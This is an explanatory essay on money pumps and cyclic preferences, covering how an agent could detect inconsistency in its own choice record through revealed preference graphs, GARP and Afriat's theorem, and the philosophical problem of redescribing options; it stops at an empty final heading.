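# How an agent could detect inconsistency in its own preferences from a record of its choices

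## Money pumps and the problem of noticing one

A money pump is a set of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Decision theorists use money pumps mostly to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The pattern they discuss most is the cycle, in which an agent prefers one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Whether such an agent could detect its own cycle is a separate question. It would have to infer from a record of its past choices that its preferences are inconsistent.

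The standard example of a money pump involves a job candidate and three contracts. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the first version in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the retelling in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to them than the difference in rank. When the dean hints that he could swap A for C, the candidate pays him $20 to do it. They then pay $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original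 contract and is $60 poorer. Because they still prefer C to A, the dean can start again.

### The terms

To prefer A to B, in the sense that matters here, is to be disposed to choose A when both are on offer. The preference is strict if the agent is not indifferent between the two, and decision theorists write it A ≻ B. Transitivity is the requirement that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, compares it to height: anyone taller than Bob is also taller than everyone shorter than Bob. The candidate breaks the requirement. A ≻ B and B ≻ C should bring A ≻ C with them, and the candidate has C ≻ A. In one line the preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, which is a cycle. (Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C also violates transitivity, but their strict preferences form no loop.)

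In economics, a utility function gives each option a number, so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If an agent prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A's number must be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which would make A's number higher than itself. An agent with a cycle in its preferences therefore has no utility function.

Sensible people can end up in this position. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. This person therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. These preferences form a cycle, though each has a sensible reason behind it. Davidson and colleagues allow that the job candidate may also have a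 good reason for each pairwise preference. They object that the preferences make a rational choice among the three contracts impossible, since whichever one the candidate picks, they prefer another.

A pump also needs a loss that the agent will accept in a trade. A souring of A, written A⁻ or A-minus, is a version of A that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Gustafsson assumes that if an agent strictly prefers A to B, there is some souring of A, perhaps A less a penny, that the agent still prefers to B (A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B). Without that assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never accepting a loss to get what it prefers. The souring need not involve money; it could be an extra hour of driving, if the agent minds the hour. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in someone freely losing money if they don't care about having more of it.

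### Why every trade looks like a gain

The candidate in the dean's office chooses myopically. Myopic choice means judging each offer in isolation, as if it were the only choice one would ever make. Trade by trade, the afternoon looks like this:

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Preference behind it | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C ≻ A | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | B ≻ C | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | A ≻ B | $60 |

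Each time, the candidate compares the contract in hand with the next contract less $20 and prefers the next one. After three trades, the candidate has contract A again but $60 less. The dean never offers a choice between contract A and contract A with $60 less, so a myopic chooser has no occasion to compare them.

The record also contains no inconsistency until the third trade. After two trades the candidate has taken C over A and B over C. Someone with an ordinary ranking (B best, then C, then A) would have done the same, and would have spent $40 to get the contract they liked best. Only the third trade rules that ranking out. In the 1955 version, Mr. S. pays $25 to move from the assistant to the associate professorship and $25 more to reach the full one. Those two trades also fit an ordinary ranking, and he starts to walk away "well satisfied" before the department head calls him back to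 mention that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant professorship.

Foresight would give an agent limited protection. Gustafsson's standard pump charges only for the last trade, and an agent who knows the whole sequence of offers in advance can reason backwards from that trade. At the third offer, it would trade B for A⁻. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A⁻, and it prefers C to A⁻. So it trades A for C, declines the second offer, and pays nothing.

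*Money-Pump Arguments* also describes the Upfront Money Pump, which works on agents who reason this way and charges them at the start. An agent that holds A is first offered A⁻, and the offers end if it accepts. If it refuses, it is offered B, and if it refuses that, it is offered C. It can predict that it would take C over A at the last offer, and B over C at the offer before that. Its first choice is therefore, in effect, between A⁻ and B. It prefers A⁻, so it accepts A⁻ and pays.

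Unlike the myopic victim, the far-sighted one leaves a record with only one entry, in which it could have had A for free but took A⁻. It predicted the choices that the other preferences in the cycle would lead it to make, but never had to make them, so a search for closed loops of trades would find none. The entry is still worth checking, because the agent appears to have paid for nothing.

Gustafsson wants to prove that cyclic preferences are irrational. He finds the myopic version unconvincing as an argument for this, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality, so he cares about the far-sighted case. The myopic case is more natural for the question of detection, because an agent that knew the whole set-up beforehand has much less left to discover.

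### Omohundro's argument

Cyclic preferences entered the discussion of artificial intelligence largely through Steve Omohundro, who was building self-improving software. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to behave like the rational agents of economics. Two talks from the same period explain the argument about cycles step by step in plain language.

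Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. That person will drive round the bay, using up time and energy, even if nobody is swindling them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, adds that adversaries have an incentive to look for an agent's irrationalities and take its money. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards rationality, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting a weakness. He thinks a self-improving system would go further by examining its own structure, considering every possible vulnerability, and removing those that would not take too many resources to remove.

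That last step assumes that the system detects its vulnerability. In the 2007 talk, the system has an incentive to remove a vulnerability "if it discovers" one. A system that stored its preferences as an explicit list could read the list and find the cycle before making any trades. But Omohundro expects that the people who first build such systems may bury the goals somewhere in an algorithm. Omohundro (2013) later wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system redesigning itself needs a precise model of its current design, especially its utility function. An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function to model. It would have to learn about its preferences some other way, and the obvious evidence is its past choices.

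Selection can remove a fault without anyone noticing it, but a system that repairs itself has to find the fault first. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a competitor and came back to attack it every day for a month. He says that if its species had evolved among such bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Faults like this are also easy to misdiagnose, because a log of the bird's attacks would look the same whether the fault was in its preferences or its beliefs. Omohundro treats the case as a vulnerability in the bird's preferences, but a bird that mistakes a reflection for a rival seems to have a false belief, and its preferences may be consistent.

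Bales reconstructs the wider argument that advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility (the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities), and concludes that the argument fails. His main reason is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity, an axiom the argument requires, which concerns trade-offs between outcomes and small risks. This objection doesn't apply to cyclic preferences, since he accepts that there is a money pump argument for transitivity. The argument he reconstructs also doesn't require a system to discover its own inconsistency. Its reason for expecting advanced systems to avoid exploitation is that substantial work will probably go into making them competent. Engineers could do that work without the system ever learning that it had once had a cycle.

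### Being vulnerable, being exploited and knowing it

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro defines exploitation as what happens when a system "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". An onlooker's opinion therefore doesn't count. If the candidate enjoys haggling with deans and thinks an afternoon of it is worth more than $60, the candidate has benefited and has not been exploited. But an agent with cyclic preferences seems to have both gained and lost by its own values, because each of the three trades was an improvement, yet together they left it with something it likes less than what it had. Under Omohundro's definition, this is a loss only if the agent compares the end with the beginning, and philosophers dispute whether that is the right comparison.

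Bales uses a weaker word, "exploitable", for an agent to whom someone could offer a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. A candidate with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A who only ever deals with honest deans is exploitable all their life but never loses money. A candidate who pays three bribes and goes home pleased to be a full professor has been exploited without knowing it. An agent can discover that it is exploitable before it loses anything, by writing down the three preferences and seeing that they form a cycle. An agent can also wrongly conclude that someone has pumped it when it had only changed its mind.

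### What detection requires

Davidson and colleagues recognized that a record of choices is weaker evidence than it looks. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each could come from a rational ranking that he holds only at that moment. If a preference is just a single choice, no set of choices can establish how anyone ranks three things. They think it more plausible that preferences are dispositions that last over a period, and that choices are evidence for them. This evidence can mislead, and they say they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after his first two choices.

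For an agent to conclude from its own record that it has gone round a money pump, then, several things have to be true:

- The record has to close a loop. This takes all three trades, including what the agent gave up each time as well as what it took. A list of bribes shows $60 spent and nothing about why.
- The options have to be the same throughout. If contract A came back with a lighter teaching load, the candidate bought something with the $60.
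- The agent's tastes have to hold still. Gustafsson simply stipulates this for his decision problems. Davidson and colleagues suggest that when a valuation changes over time one may treat the alternative itself as a new one, so that A on Monday and A on Friday are different things. An agent that used this device freely could explain away any cycle in its record.
- Errors have to be few. A candidate with an ordinary ranking who once misreads a salary can produce the same three trades as a candidate with a cycle.
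- The agent has to have lost something it wanted to keep, whether money, time, energy or anything else it would rather have more of.

An agent can tell from a log that records only its trades whether they form a loop, but not whether it meant each choice or whether its preferences changed between trades.

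## Finding a cycle in a record of choices

An agent can look for a cycle by turning its choice record into a directed graph. It draws a point for each option and, for each choice, an arrow from the option it took to the option it refused. A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. The job candidate's three trades give the arrows C → A, B → C and A → B, which form the cycle A → B → C → A.

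If there were more than two options on offer, the option taken gets an arrow to each of the others. Suppose someone keeps this record of a week of canteen lunches:

| Day | On offer | Taken | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | soup, salad, curry | soup | soup → salad, soup → curry |
| Tuesday | salad, pasta | salad | salad → pasta |
| Wednesday | curry, sandwich | curry | curry → sandwich |
| Thursday | pasta, soup | pasta | pasta → soup |
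| Friday | pasta, sandwich | pasta | pasta → sandwich |

To search the record, the diner picks any option, say curry, and follows the arrows. The only arrow from curry leads to the sandwich, and no arrow leaves the sandwich. Neither can be on a closed path, so the diner crosses both out and starts again from soup. One arrow from soup leads to curry, which is already crossed out. The other begins the closed path soup → salad → pasta → soup. No two of these choices contradict each other, so someone who compared the days in pairs would find nothing wrong.

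### Why the refused options matter

Without the column of what was on offer, the record would be soup, salad, curry, pasta, pasta. That list gives no arrows, so it is compatible with any preferences. The column also has to be accurate. If the canteen had run out of salad before the diner arrived on Monday, the diner never turned salad down, so the arrow from soup to salad and the cycle that depends on it would both be false.

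Economists who study other people's choices often don't know which options each person was choosing from. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* that inference from choice to preference breaks down without this information. If a person had only one option, for example, taking it reveals nothing about what they like. The researcher may simply lack the data, such as which colleges admitted a student, or the person may never have considered some of the available options. The same researchers examined households' choices of deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays) for car collision insurance. For more than three in four households, standard expected utility theory could explain the choice only if the household had considered just some of the available deductibles.

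An agent that reads its own log can make the same mistake if the log lists every available option, including those the agent overlooked. A choice should not add an arrow between the chosen option and an overlooked one.

### Preference or indifference

The diner could also like soup, salad and pasta equally and take whichever is nearest at each lunch. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) sets out a common convention that treats a chosen option as strictly preferred to every other available option. But people who are indifferent still have to take something. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, calls this "indifferent selection" and shows that a single choice is not enough to distinguish it from a real preference.

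*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a 1959 passage in which Davidson and Marschak noted that one could interpret every inconsistency, including a loop of three choices, as a sign of indifference between the options. They thought that doing so "would probably make indifference all-pervasive".

Danan builds on a suggestion the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1954: add a small sum of money to the refused option and offer the choice again. Suppose the canteen takes ten cents off the salad. If the diner was indifferent between soup and salad, any discount should make them switch. If they stay with soup, they strictly prefer it. If they switch, they were either indifferent or had a preference for soup worth less than ten cents, and only smaller discounts could help tell which. Danan proves that the method recovers an agent's preferences as long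 as those preferences have no sudden jumps and every option has a slightly better one close to it.

The dean unintentionally ran a version of this test. The candidate paid $20 to swap contract A for contract C, so they must strictly prefer C to A. The other two bribes show that the preferences behind the other two arrows are also strict. A record that includes prices paid can therefore rule out indifference, unlike a record of free lunches.

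Payments complicate the graph. If the labels include the money, the candidate's arrows are C − $20 → A, then B − $40 → C − $20, then A − $60 → B − $40. These form a chain from A − $60 to A, which needs an arrow from A to A − $60 to become a cycle. The candidate never made that choice, but it follows from their preference for having the $60 over not having it. An agent searching its own record has to add such arrows itself, using what it knows about which things it wants more of.

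### Purchases

Shoppers rarely record what they decided against, but an economist can infer much of it from prices. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. If another bundle would have cost no more than the one the shopper bought that day, the shopper could have bought it but chose not to.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two goods, which could be rice and beans. On the first day, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and the shopper buys one kilo of rice and two of beans. On the second day, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two kilos of rice and one of beans.

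| | Cost of (1 rice, 2 beans) | Cost of (2 rice, 1 beans) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, prices (1, 2) | **$5** (bought) | $4 |
| Day 2, prices (2, 1) | $4 | **$5** (bought) |

Each day the shopper paid $5 for one bundle when the other cost $4. The first purchase gives an arrow from the first bundle to the second, and the second purchase gives an arrow back. Swapping the two days' purchases would have saved the shopper $2 on the same food, and a trader who knew the shopper's plans could have made that $2 instead.

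The general definitions use the same cost comparison. In them, xᵢ is the bundle bought on occasion i, pᵢ denotes the prices on that occasion, and pᵢ·xⱼ is the cost of bundle xⱼ at those prices.

- Bundle xᵢ is *directly revealed preferred* to xⱼ if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ, meaning that the shopper bought xᵢ when xⱼ cost no more. The relation is strict if xⱼ cost less.
- Bundle xᵢ is *indirectly revealed preferred* to xⱼ if a chain of direct relations leads from xᵢ to xⱼ.
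- A record satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, if it never happens that xᵢ is indirectly revealed preferred to xⱼ while xⱼ is strictly and directly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

GARP forbids any closed path in the graph that includes a strict arrow. It allows a closed path on which every alternative cost the same as the purchase, because an indifferent shopper could produce one.

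When a shopper passes up a cheaper bundle, the choice counts as evidence that they strictly prefer the one they bought, because they could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on a little more of everything. This assumes that the shopper wants more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, show why some such assumption is necessary. Without one, no record could count as inconsistent, because a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases.

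The word "indirectly" matters as soon as there are three goods. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, repeat a textbook case with three purchases. Each bundle cost 22 when the shopper bought it, and the other costs were as follows:

| | Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices 1 | **22** | 13 | 25 |
| Prices 2 | 25 | **22** | 13 |
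| Prices 3 | 13 | 25 | **22** |

The shopper took bundle 1 when bundle 2 was cheaper, bundle 2 when bundle 3 was cheaper, and bundle 3 when bundle 1 was cheaper. This is the same loop as the job candidate's. No two purchases conflict, because the shopper couldn't afford bundle 1 when buying bundle 2, bundle 2 when buying bundle 3, or bundle 3 when buying bundle 1. If there had been only two goods, checking every pair of purchases would have been enough to detect any inconsistency. Aguiar and colleagues also report that GARP violations are routine in field and laboratory data but pairwise contradictions are not, so an agent that checked its purchases only in pairs could miss much of the inconsistency that people show.

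### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the amount of each good could have produced it. It is easy to show that any record produced by such a function satisfies GARP, because a closed path with a strict arrow would make some bundle's utility higher than itself. The job candidate has no utility function for the same reason.

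The other direction is more surprising, because a record without such a path contains no other evidence against a fixed utility function. Another test of the same record could find such evidence only by assuming more about the shopper's preferences.

The theorem also turns the search for a loop into a search for numbers. GARP holds exactly when each purchase i can have a utility level uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

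uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ (pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

The utility of bundle j can exceed that of bundle i by at most the value of the extra money j would have cost when i was bought. In the rice and beans example, the other bundle cost a dollar less on each day, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers must be positive. When suitable numbers exist, they also give a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uᵢ + λᵢ (pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ) across all purchases i in the record.

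Testing a long record takes little computation. Hal Varian's traditional method follows all the chains to find every indirect relation, then looks for a strict arrow that runs against one of them. As usually implemented, it takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of purchases. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma give a faster method, which sorts the purchases into groups within which every purchase can be reached from every other along the arrows. The record violates GARP if any group has a strict arrow inside it. The work grows only with the square of the number of purchases, so a record of 1,000 takes on the order of a million steps, compared with a billion for the older method. Most agents therefore have enough computing power to find a cycle in the record, but the record may not contain one even if the agent's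 preferences do.

### Choices that never came up

If the canteen had never offered pasta and soup on the same day, the diner's record would contain no closed path, even if the diner's preferences were cyclic. A record of purchases can also fail to reveal a cycle. If a shopper spends $5 on Monday and $10 on Tuesday at unchanged prices, the shopper couldn't have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday, so the two purchases can't contradict each other, whatever the shopper's preferences.

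Economists call this a problem of power, which is a test's ability to detect inconsistent choosers. To measure power, they need a model of how an inconsistent chooser behaves. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual model to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random among the bundles that use up their budget. In 1987, Stephen Bronars used this model to calculate how often a test would detect such consumers.

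Suppose someone spends $5 each day on a random mix of rice and beans. The purchases conflict only if each day's mix was also affordable on the other day. On the first day the shopper could buy up to five kilos of rice, and the mixes with less than 1⅔ kilos, a third of the possibilities, would also have been affordable on the second day. The second day mirrors the first, so the chance of a conflict is ⅓ × ⅓, or one in nine. A person who chose at random would therefore pass the test eight times out of nine.

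Adding goods tends to make this worse. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, start from a similar two-good case in which 82% of all possible behaviour passes GARP. With a third good, about 95% passes. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the figure approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A cycle can form only if at least one bundle is weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. With many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money across so many of them that the price differences average out.

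Crawford and Tian then ran simulations using price variation from the grocery shopping of 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, more than 95% of random behaviour passed GARP once there were 11 goods. With fifty purchases, it took 20 goods to reach 95%, so a longer record helps only a little. A weekly grocery shop involves many more than 20 goods, so a household whose receipts pass GARP has learned very little about its own consistency.

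These figures describe people who choose at random, which someone with cyclic preferences doesn't do. A single stable cycle among three options might show up sooner than the figures suggest if those options are often offered together, or never if they aren't. Economists use the random chooser mainly because they find it hard to agree on a more realistic kind of inconsistency.

A test can be much better at detecting inconsistency if the tester chooses the questions. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) reports an experiment on whether people make related decisions jointly or one at a time. It calculates that random choices would pass one comparison of two decisions 43% of the time, but would pass the strictest test of the full set only about once in ten million. Some designs can make inconsistency harder to detect, such as setting each new budget so that the previous bundle is only just affordable.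 In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods, random behaviour passed the test 97% of the time with these budgets, compared with 77% with their ordinary simulated budgets.

An agent checking its own preferences can also choose which options to compare. The diner could ask themselves which they would take if the canteen offered only pasta and soup. Ten options make 45 pairs, and once the agent has a strict preference for each pair, it only needs to look for loops of three, because the options in any longer loop include three that form a loop. Suppose the arrows run A → B → C → D → A. The agent has also compared A with C. If it chose A, then A → C → D → A is a loop, and if it chose C, then A → B → C → A is a loop.

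### An agent that never goes round the loop

A far-sighted agent may lose out because its preferences form a cycle before it makes the choices that would reveal the cycle. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) introduced an example called the Upfront Money Pump. A dealer offers to replace the agent's A with A⁻, a slightly worse version of A, then with B, then with C, and stops as soon as the agent accepts. The agent reasons back from the last choice (backward induction) and works out that refusing A⁻ would leave it with B, which it likes less, so it takes A⁻. The same scheme works on a loop of any length, with the other options offered in turn after A⁻, and the agent still makes only one trade.

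An agent that plans ahead can still leave a whole cycle in its record. In an older money pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe, the dealer repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. Backward induction then leads the agent to make all three trades, from A to C to B to A⁻, so the record contains the whole cycle.

The single trade in the Upfront Money Pump gives only an arrow from A⁻ to A. If the agent adds an arrow from A to A⁻, because it would rather keep the money, the two form a closed path. This tells the agent that it took something worse than what it already had. The agent can't tell from this entry that a cycle was the reason, since it might have misread the offer or paid to stop the dealer's offers. If the agent had also recorded its predictions, which contain the rest of the cycle, it would have C → A, B → C and A⁻ → B. Together with A → A⁻, these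 form a loop through all four options.

In another case, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz take from an earlier paper by Rabinowicz, even the suspicious entry is missing. The agent holds A, and the dealer offers B for A, then C for B, then A⁺ for C, where A⁺ is A with some extra money. The dealing ends at the first refusal. The agent prefers C to A⁺, so it would refuse the last offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B, so it would refuse that offer too. The first offer is then a choice between A and B, and the agent keeps A. It could have had A and the extra money by accepting all three offers. Its log of trades is empty, and its log of choices has one entry, A over B, which fits an ordinary ranking.

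## When the same option counts as two options

Whether a choice record contains a cycle depends on which entries the agent counts as the same option. The job candidate's three trades form a cycle only because the candidate ends up with the original contract. Contracts are easy to compare, but many options change with the circumstances in which the agent chooses them. If the record uses one name for such an option throughout, it can contain a cycle even when the agent's preferences don't.

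The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and he takes a pear. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple. The first choice gives the arrow pear → apple and the second gives apple → pear, so the two form a loop.

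Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the guest breaks one of the weakest consistency conditions in the theory of choice. Chernoff's condition requires that if an agent takes one option and refuses another, it should not take the second and refuse the first when more options are added to the menu (the set of options on offer). But the guest is only being polite, since it's rude to take the last fruit of its kind. He prefers apples to pears, but prefers a pear to the last apple.

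Sen's dessert example gives a loop of three. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a visitor whose friend offers two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the visitor leaves:

| On offer | Taken | Arrow | Arrow after redescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| big apple, orange | big apple | big apple → orange | big apple (leaving an orange) → orange |
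| orange, small apple | orange | orange → small apple | orange → small apple |
| small apple, big apple | small apple | small apple → big apple | small apple → big apple (leaving the small one) |

The arrows in the third column form a loop. Those in the last column form a chain, because taking the big apple now counts as two options. It is greedy when it leaves the friend with the small apple and harmless when it leaves an orange. Philosophers use the term "reindividuation" for redescribing options in a way that changes what counts as one option.

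### Menus that carry information

In another of Sen's examples, a man asks a woman he has just met to have coffee with him, and she accepts instead of going home. He then mentions that they could also smoke marijuana together. She turns down both and goes home, because the added option has taught her something about him. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar case in 1957, about a restaurant customer who orders fish when the menu lists only steak and fish. When the waiter says there are also frog's legs and fried snails, the customer switches to steak, because he takes those dishes as a sign of a good restaurant and trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak.

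Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate these cases from the fruit tray. The guest cares about the menu itself, since an apple can only be the last one on a particular tray. The customer uses the menu only as evidence of the steak's quality, which one can describe without mentioning frog's legs.

An agent can therefore test the explanation. If the frog's legs mattered only as a sign of good cooking, a reliable review should also lead the customer to order steak from the short menu. The guest at the party would take an apple if there were a second one, but no review would change the guest's choice.

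### Maurice's holiday

The philosopher John Broome discussed a traveller called Maurice in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, so his choices form a cycle.

Maurice replies that staying at home is two options, because it makes him look like a coward when he could have gone mountaineering but not when he could have gone to Rome. Mamou writes Hᵣ for staying at home when the alternative is Rome (R), and Hₘ for staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering (M). Maurice's preferences are then Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ, which is an ordinary ranking of four options.

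The same three choices can have a different explanation. Mamou invents a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes exactly the choices Maurice makes. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so for her Rome is the option that counts as two. Splitting any option in a loop removes the loop, and an observer can't tell from the three choices alone which split is right, or whether any is.

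### Why unlimited redescription is a problem

If Maurice may split an option, it is hard to say why another agent may not. Broome called the result the emptiness problem. Applied to a choice record, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with a cycle in its record has taken each option in the cycle on one occasion and refused it on another.
2. Any two occasions differ in some way, such as the date or the other options on offer.
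3. Any difference between two occasions is enough to make the option on the first a different option from the one on the second.
4. So no option ever comes up twice, and no record contains a cycle.

Ordinary differences between options are enough to produce this result. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider an agent that includes the whole menu in the name of each option, so that "an apple from a tray of ten pears and one apple" differs from "an apple from a tray of ten pears and two apples". Each option then belongs to only one menu. If the agent refuses an option there, it never chooses that option elsewhere, so no arrow leaves it and no path is longer than one step. The agent can still contradict itself by choosing differently from the same menu on different days, but adding the date to each name rules that out too. It is then logically impossible for the agent to break a consistency condition,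 so it learns nothing from passing the test.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) describes redescription as a strategy that theorists use to defend their axioms against counterexamples. A victim of a money pump could use the same strategy. The job candidate could say that a professorship held after trying the other two contracts is a different job from the original one, and worth the extra $60.

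Broome aimed the argument at followers of David Hume, who held that no preference is unreasonable in itself. Mamou calls the target moderate Humeanism, the view that people may prefer anything as long as their preferences are consistent with each other. Broome argues that if people can also describe options however they like, consistency rules nothing out. A moderate Humean must therefore either accept any pattern of choices or admit that some individual preferences are irrational.

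### Limits on redescription

A search for cycles is meaningful only if the agent doesn't let every difference split one option into two. Broome suggested two ways to limit splitting or its effects. One is a principle of individuation, which counts two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. The other is a requirement of indifference, which lets the agent draw as many distinctions as it likes, as long as it is indifferent between any two outcomes that no justifier separates. Either way, if nothing justifies a preference between Maurice's two ways of staying at home, he can't rank one above Rome and the other below mountaineering.

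Gustafsson proposes the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This is close to Broome's principle, but the two could give different results for whims, which are preferences that nothing justifies. If it is sometimes rational to prefer one outcome to another on a whim, the two outcomes are different under Gustafsson's principle but the same under Broome's.

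In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences takes A⁻ when it could have kept A, because it foresees that refusing would leave it with B. Gustafsson considers the objection that the agent might prefer A⁻ to B and still prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". It would then refuse the first offer, take B, and pay nothing. An agent that had already paid could also use the longer description to explain the payment away. Its preference for A over A⁻ would not apply to "A⁻ when I could have kept A", so the payment would no longer be part of a cycle in its record.

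By Broome's principle, the agent has to ask whether the missed chance to keep A justifies a preference. The contract and the money are the same with or without that chance, so if nothing else matters, it doesn't. Gustafsson agrees, holding that rationality requires indifference between A⁻ and "A⁻ when I could have kept A". Under both principles, then, the two are the same option, and the agent has paid for something it could have had for free.

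This verdict depends on whether it is rational to care about a missed chance. Someone who regrets missed chances might say that the regret makes A⁻ worse. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility and restrict what the utility function can look like, though he reports that Baccelli and Mongin call this approach to regret "utterly unpractical". It would help an agent reading its own record to log the regret itself rather than "when I could have kept A", which describes only this one case. Regret can follow many different choices, so the agent can check whether it avoids regret elsewhere.

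Gustafsson treats Maurice's case similarly. Maurice's claim that he prefers Hᵣ to mountaineering is hard to test because he can never choose between them. If mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is no longer Hᵣ. But Gustafsson thinks Maurice may rationally care about cowardice, not about which alternatives are on offer. Hᵣ is then the same option as staying at home without being a coward, and Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering. Suppose a doctor tells him, in front of his friends, to rest his knee for a week. If he still chooses the mountains, his preferences again form a loop, which cowardice can't explain: he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice.

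### Objections to the limits

Broome's principle is only as clear as our judgements about what justifies a preference. Mamou takes it to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Gustafsson, using a very similar principle, thinks that only one of them involves cowardice and that Maurice may care about this. An agent applying Broome's principle to its own log would need to settle that disagreement before it could draw the arrows.

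The philosopher James Dreier objected in 1996 that Broome's limits are too strict. He thinks Maurice's preferences are rational if Maurice cares about how staying at home relates to the alternative, but irrational if he hasn't noticed the loop or has noticed it and doesn't care. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering in a thought experiment. Mamou replies that Mauricette's choices seem just as reasonable, yet she fails this test because she likes skiing better than staying at home. Dreier could extend the test to every option that might split, but the agent would then have to compare many impossible pairs before it could call itself rational.

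Mamou also argues that moderate Humeans can accept some limits. In his view, decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and a separate theory would have to settle whether that description is legitimate. This may be enough to defend the Humean position, but it doesn't yet give an agent a rule for interpreting its record of choices.

An objection specific to Gustafsson's principle uses his own example of a coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. Suppose rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same. Then, under the principle, one lump is the same option as two, and two is the same option as three, but one is not the same as three. That is impossible, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. Gustafsson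 replies that the drinker can tell the cups apart indirectly. A cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two lumps doesn't, so the cups with one and two lumps differ. An agent can likewise use its log to tell two options apart by how each compares with other options.

A broader difficulty is that both principles depend on a standard of rationality that the choices don't contain, and a thoroughgoing Humean won't accept such a standard. The need for one fits Sen's view that choices alone can't settle whether someone is consistent.

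### Grouping the circumstances

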